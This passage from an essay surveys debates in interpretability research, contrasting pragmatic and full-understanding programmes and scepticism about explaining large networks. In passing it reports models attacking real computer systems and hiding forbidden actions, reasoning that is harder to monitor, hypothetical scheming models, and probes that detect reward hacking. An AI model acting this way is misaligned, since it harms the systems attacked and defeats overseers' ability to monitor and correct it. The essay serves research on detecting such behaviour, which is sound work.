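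Nanda and colleagues' strongest argument is that they would have learned much faster from practical tests. They spent much of 2024 reducing autoencoders' reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but could not say what a lower error meant for anything people wanted to do. They also list obstacles to complete explanations, including dictionary errors that show no sign of disappearing, self-repair, and agents whose behaviour depends on many sampled tokens and calls to outside tools.

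They accept that the ambitious programme could succeed and don't want it to stop, but they want to judge it by results on tasks instead of approximation error. A detailed reverse-engineered account that beat prompting and probes on important problems should change their minds. Confidence that advanced AI is far off might also change their minds, since part of their case depends on wanting results within about ten years.

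The choice of tasks is a weak point. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark even if it catches only models that explicitly think "I should lie now". *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more broadly that comparing interpretability with black-box methods selects for research that improves a score, whether or not it produces understanding. It also argues that nobody can trace a natural language autoencoder's description back to the part of the activation that led to it, so the description may include thoughts the model never had.

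Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The team long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

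One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The team also needs to find out why models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

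Monitoring mostly means detecting known properties, which partial tools can do. Finding the cause of an incident is harder, because two explanations can fit the same record and call for different remedies. Suppose a model attacked a real company during a test. Training it to better weigh evidence about whether a target is real might help if it believed the company was simulated, but not if it would have attacked even knowing the company was real. Researchers need an experiment that distinguishes these explanations, but they don't need to explain the whole model. Lindsey's case for urgency would weaken if models' written reasoning stayed informative, or if black-box experiments identified causes just as well.

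### The case for full understanding

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between pragmatic researchers and those who want a full, bottom-up understanding of neural networks, and argues that each side has noticed something important. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's study of GPT-4's activations, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to Nanda and colleagues. Gao mainly argues that mechanisms matter most when behaviour can't separate two hypotheses. For example, a model that is honest and one that is biding its time may give the same answers in every test. Gao compares moving from behaviour to mechanisms to switching from guessing based on printed messages to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing at each step.

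The argument identifies a gap in pragmatic tests. A probe learns from labelled examples, and researchers can't label examples of scheming if they can't tell which models are scheming. They can train a model to scheme and use that instead, but a model that develops scheming naturally may work differently. But this doesn't show that researchers need a complete explanation, because one mechanism might be enough to distinguish a scheming model from one that isn't scheming.

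Defenders also think full understanding is more achievable than it looks. Gao points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including in models trained with mostly zero weights. Cammarata thinks the outlook is far better than the field feared, because researchers can study a network's own neurons and have AI agents run the experiments. If that is right, dictionary errors are a much weaker reason to give up. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is confident that researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are widely used.

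The two programmes compete for researchers more than they contradict each other. Goodfire, for example, also does work that fits the pragmatic programme. In September 2026, its *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and introduced probes that detect it.

The case for the ambitious programme would be much weaker if circuits at a fixed level of faithfulness became too large to use as models grew. It would also be weaker if detailed explanations were no better than probes at predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where understanding a mechanism should help most.

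### Are networks too complex to reduce?

Potts (2025) observes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott explain their scepticism in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour comes from too many interacting parts to explain one part at a time. They doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Meteorologists forecast storms without tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott similarly prefer to study large-scale patterns in a model's representations.

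Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly make the opposite assumption. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They defend some optimism on the grounds that a network can generalise only by learning regularities in its training data, and that regularities make a short description possible.

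But a shorter description may still be too long to understand. Compressing a trillion-parameter model a thousandfold would leave a billion numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that models sometimes memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and the conjecture doesn't cover these cases. A compact mechanistic account that correctly predicted a large model's behaviour in new situations would be strong evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott's view, while repeated failure to explain small networks that generalise well would be evidence against the conjecture.

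Even if an understandable explanation exists, standard methods may not find it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the chip used in early Atari consoles and Apple computers, which has about 3,500 transistors, and studied it with methods from neuroscience while it ran three video games. In one experiment, they disabled transistors one at a time and found that some were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other two games.

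The transistors that mattered only in Donkey Kong carry out basic operations, such as part of an addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they represent the game. Someone who just wanted to stop Donkey Kong on that chip could use the result, but someone who relied on the label "Donkey Kong transistors" might wrongly predict what would happen when the chip ran a fourth game. Engineers designed the chip, so an explanation that people can understand exists. Jonas and Kording had access to every transistor, but their analyses still did not recover how the chip processes information.

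Interpretability researchers can partly answer this warning because they can test hypotheses as well as look for patterns. If they suspect that a group of transistors adds two numbers, they can set the inputs to 3 and 4 and check whether the output is 7. Patching experiments can test a proposed algorithm in the same way. The warning applies most directly to studies in which researchers ablate components, see which tasks fail, and name the components after those tasks.

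### More than one explanation

Biologists often accept several explanations of the same event. In 1961, Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of August 25. A physiological answer is that the bird's body responded to shorter days and to the weather. An evolutionary answer is that warblers evolved to migrate because those that stayed would have starved in winter. Both answers can be correct because they address different questions. Sandra Mitchell and other philosophers of biology go further, arguing that scientists need several models at different levels to understand complex systems, and that they combine these models to explain particular cases.

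A neural network's behaviour can also have more than one true explanation. An account of how training produced the behaviour and a description of the circuit that carries it out can both be true. So can a description of a curve in activation space and a description of the neurons that write to it. On this view, researchers can explain parts of a network without first finding one privileged list of features.

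Even under pluralism, some explanations contradict each other. Suppose one biologist thinks only shorter days made the warbler leave, and another thinks only colder nights did. They predict different results if they keep some warblers in long artificial days and lower the temperature, so at least one of them is wrong. Likewise, two explanations of a network can't both be right if they disagree about what happens when somebody changes it. As in the XOR network, an explanation can be right about one layer and still mislead about the effect of a change elsewhere.

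This requirement is weaker than uniqueness. If two dictionaries predict the same effect for every change to the activations, choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If their predictions differ for some change, researchers can make that change and see which dictionary is wrong.
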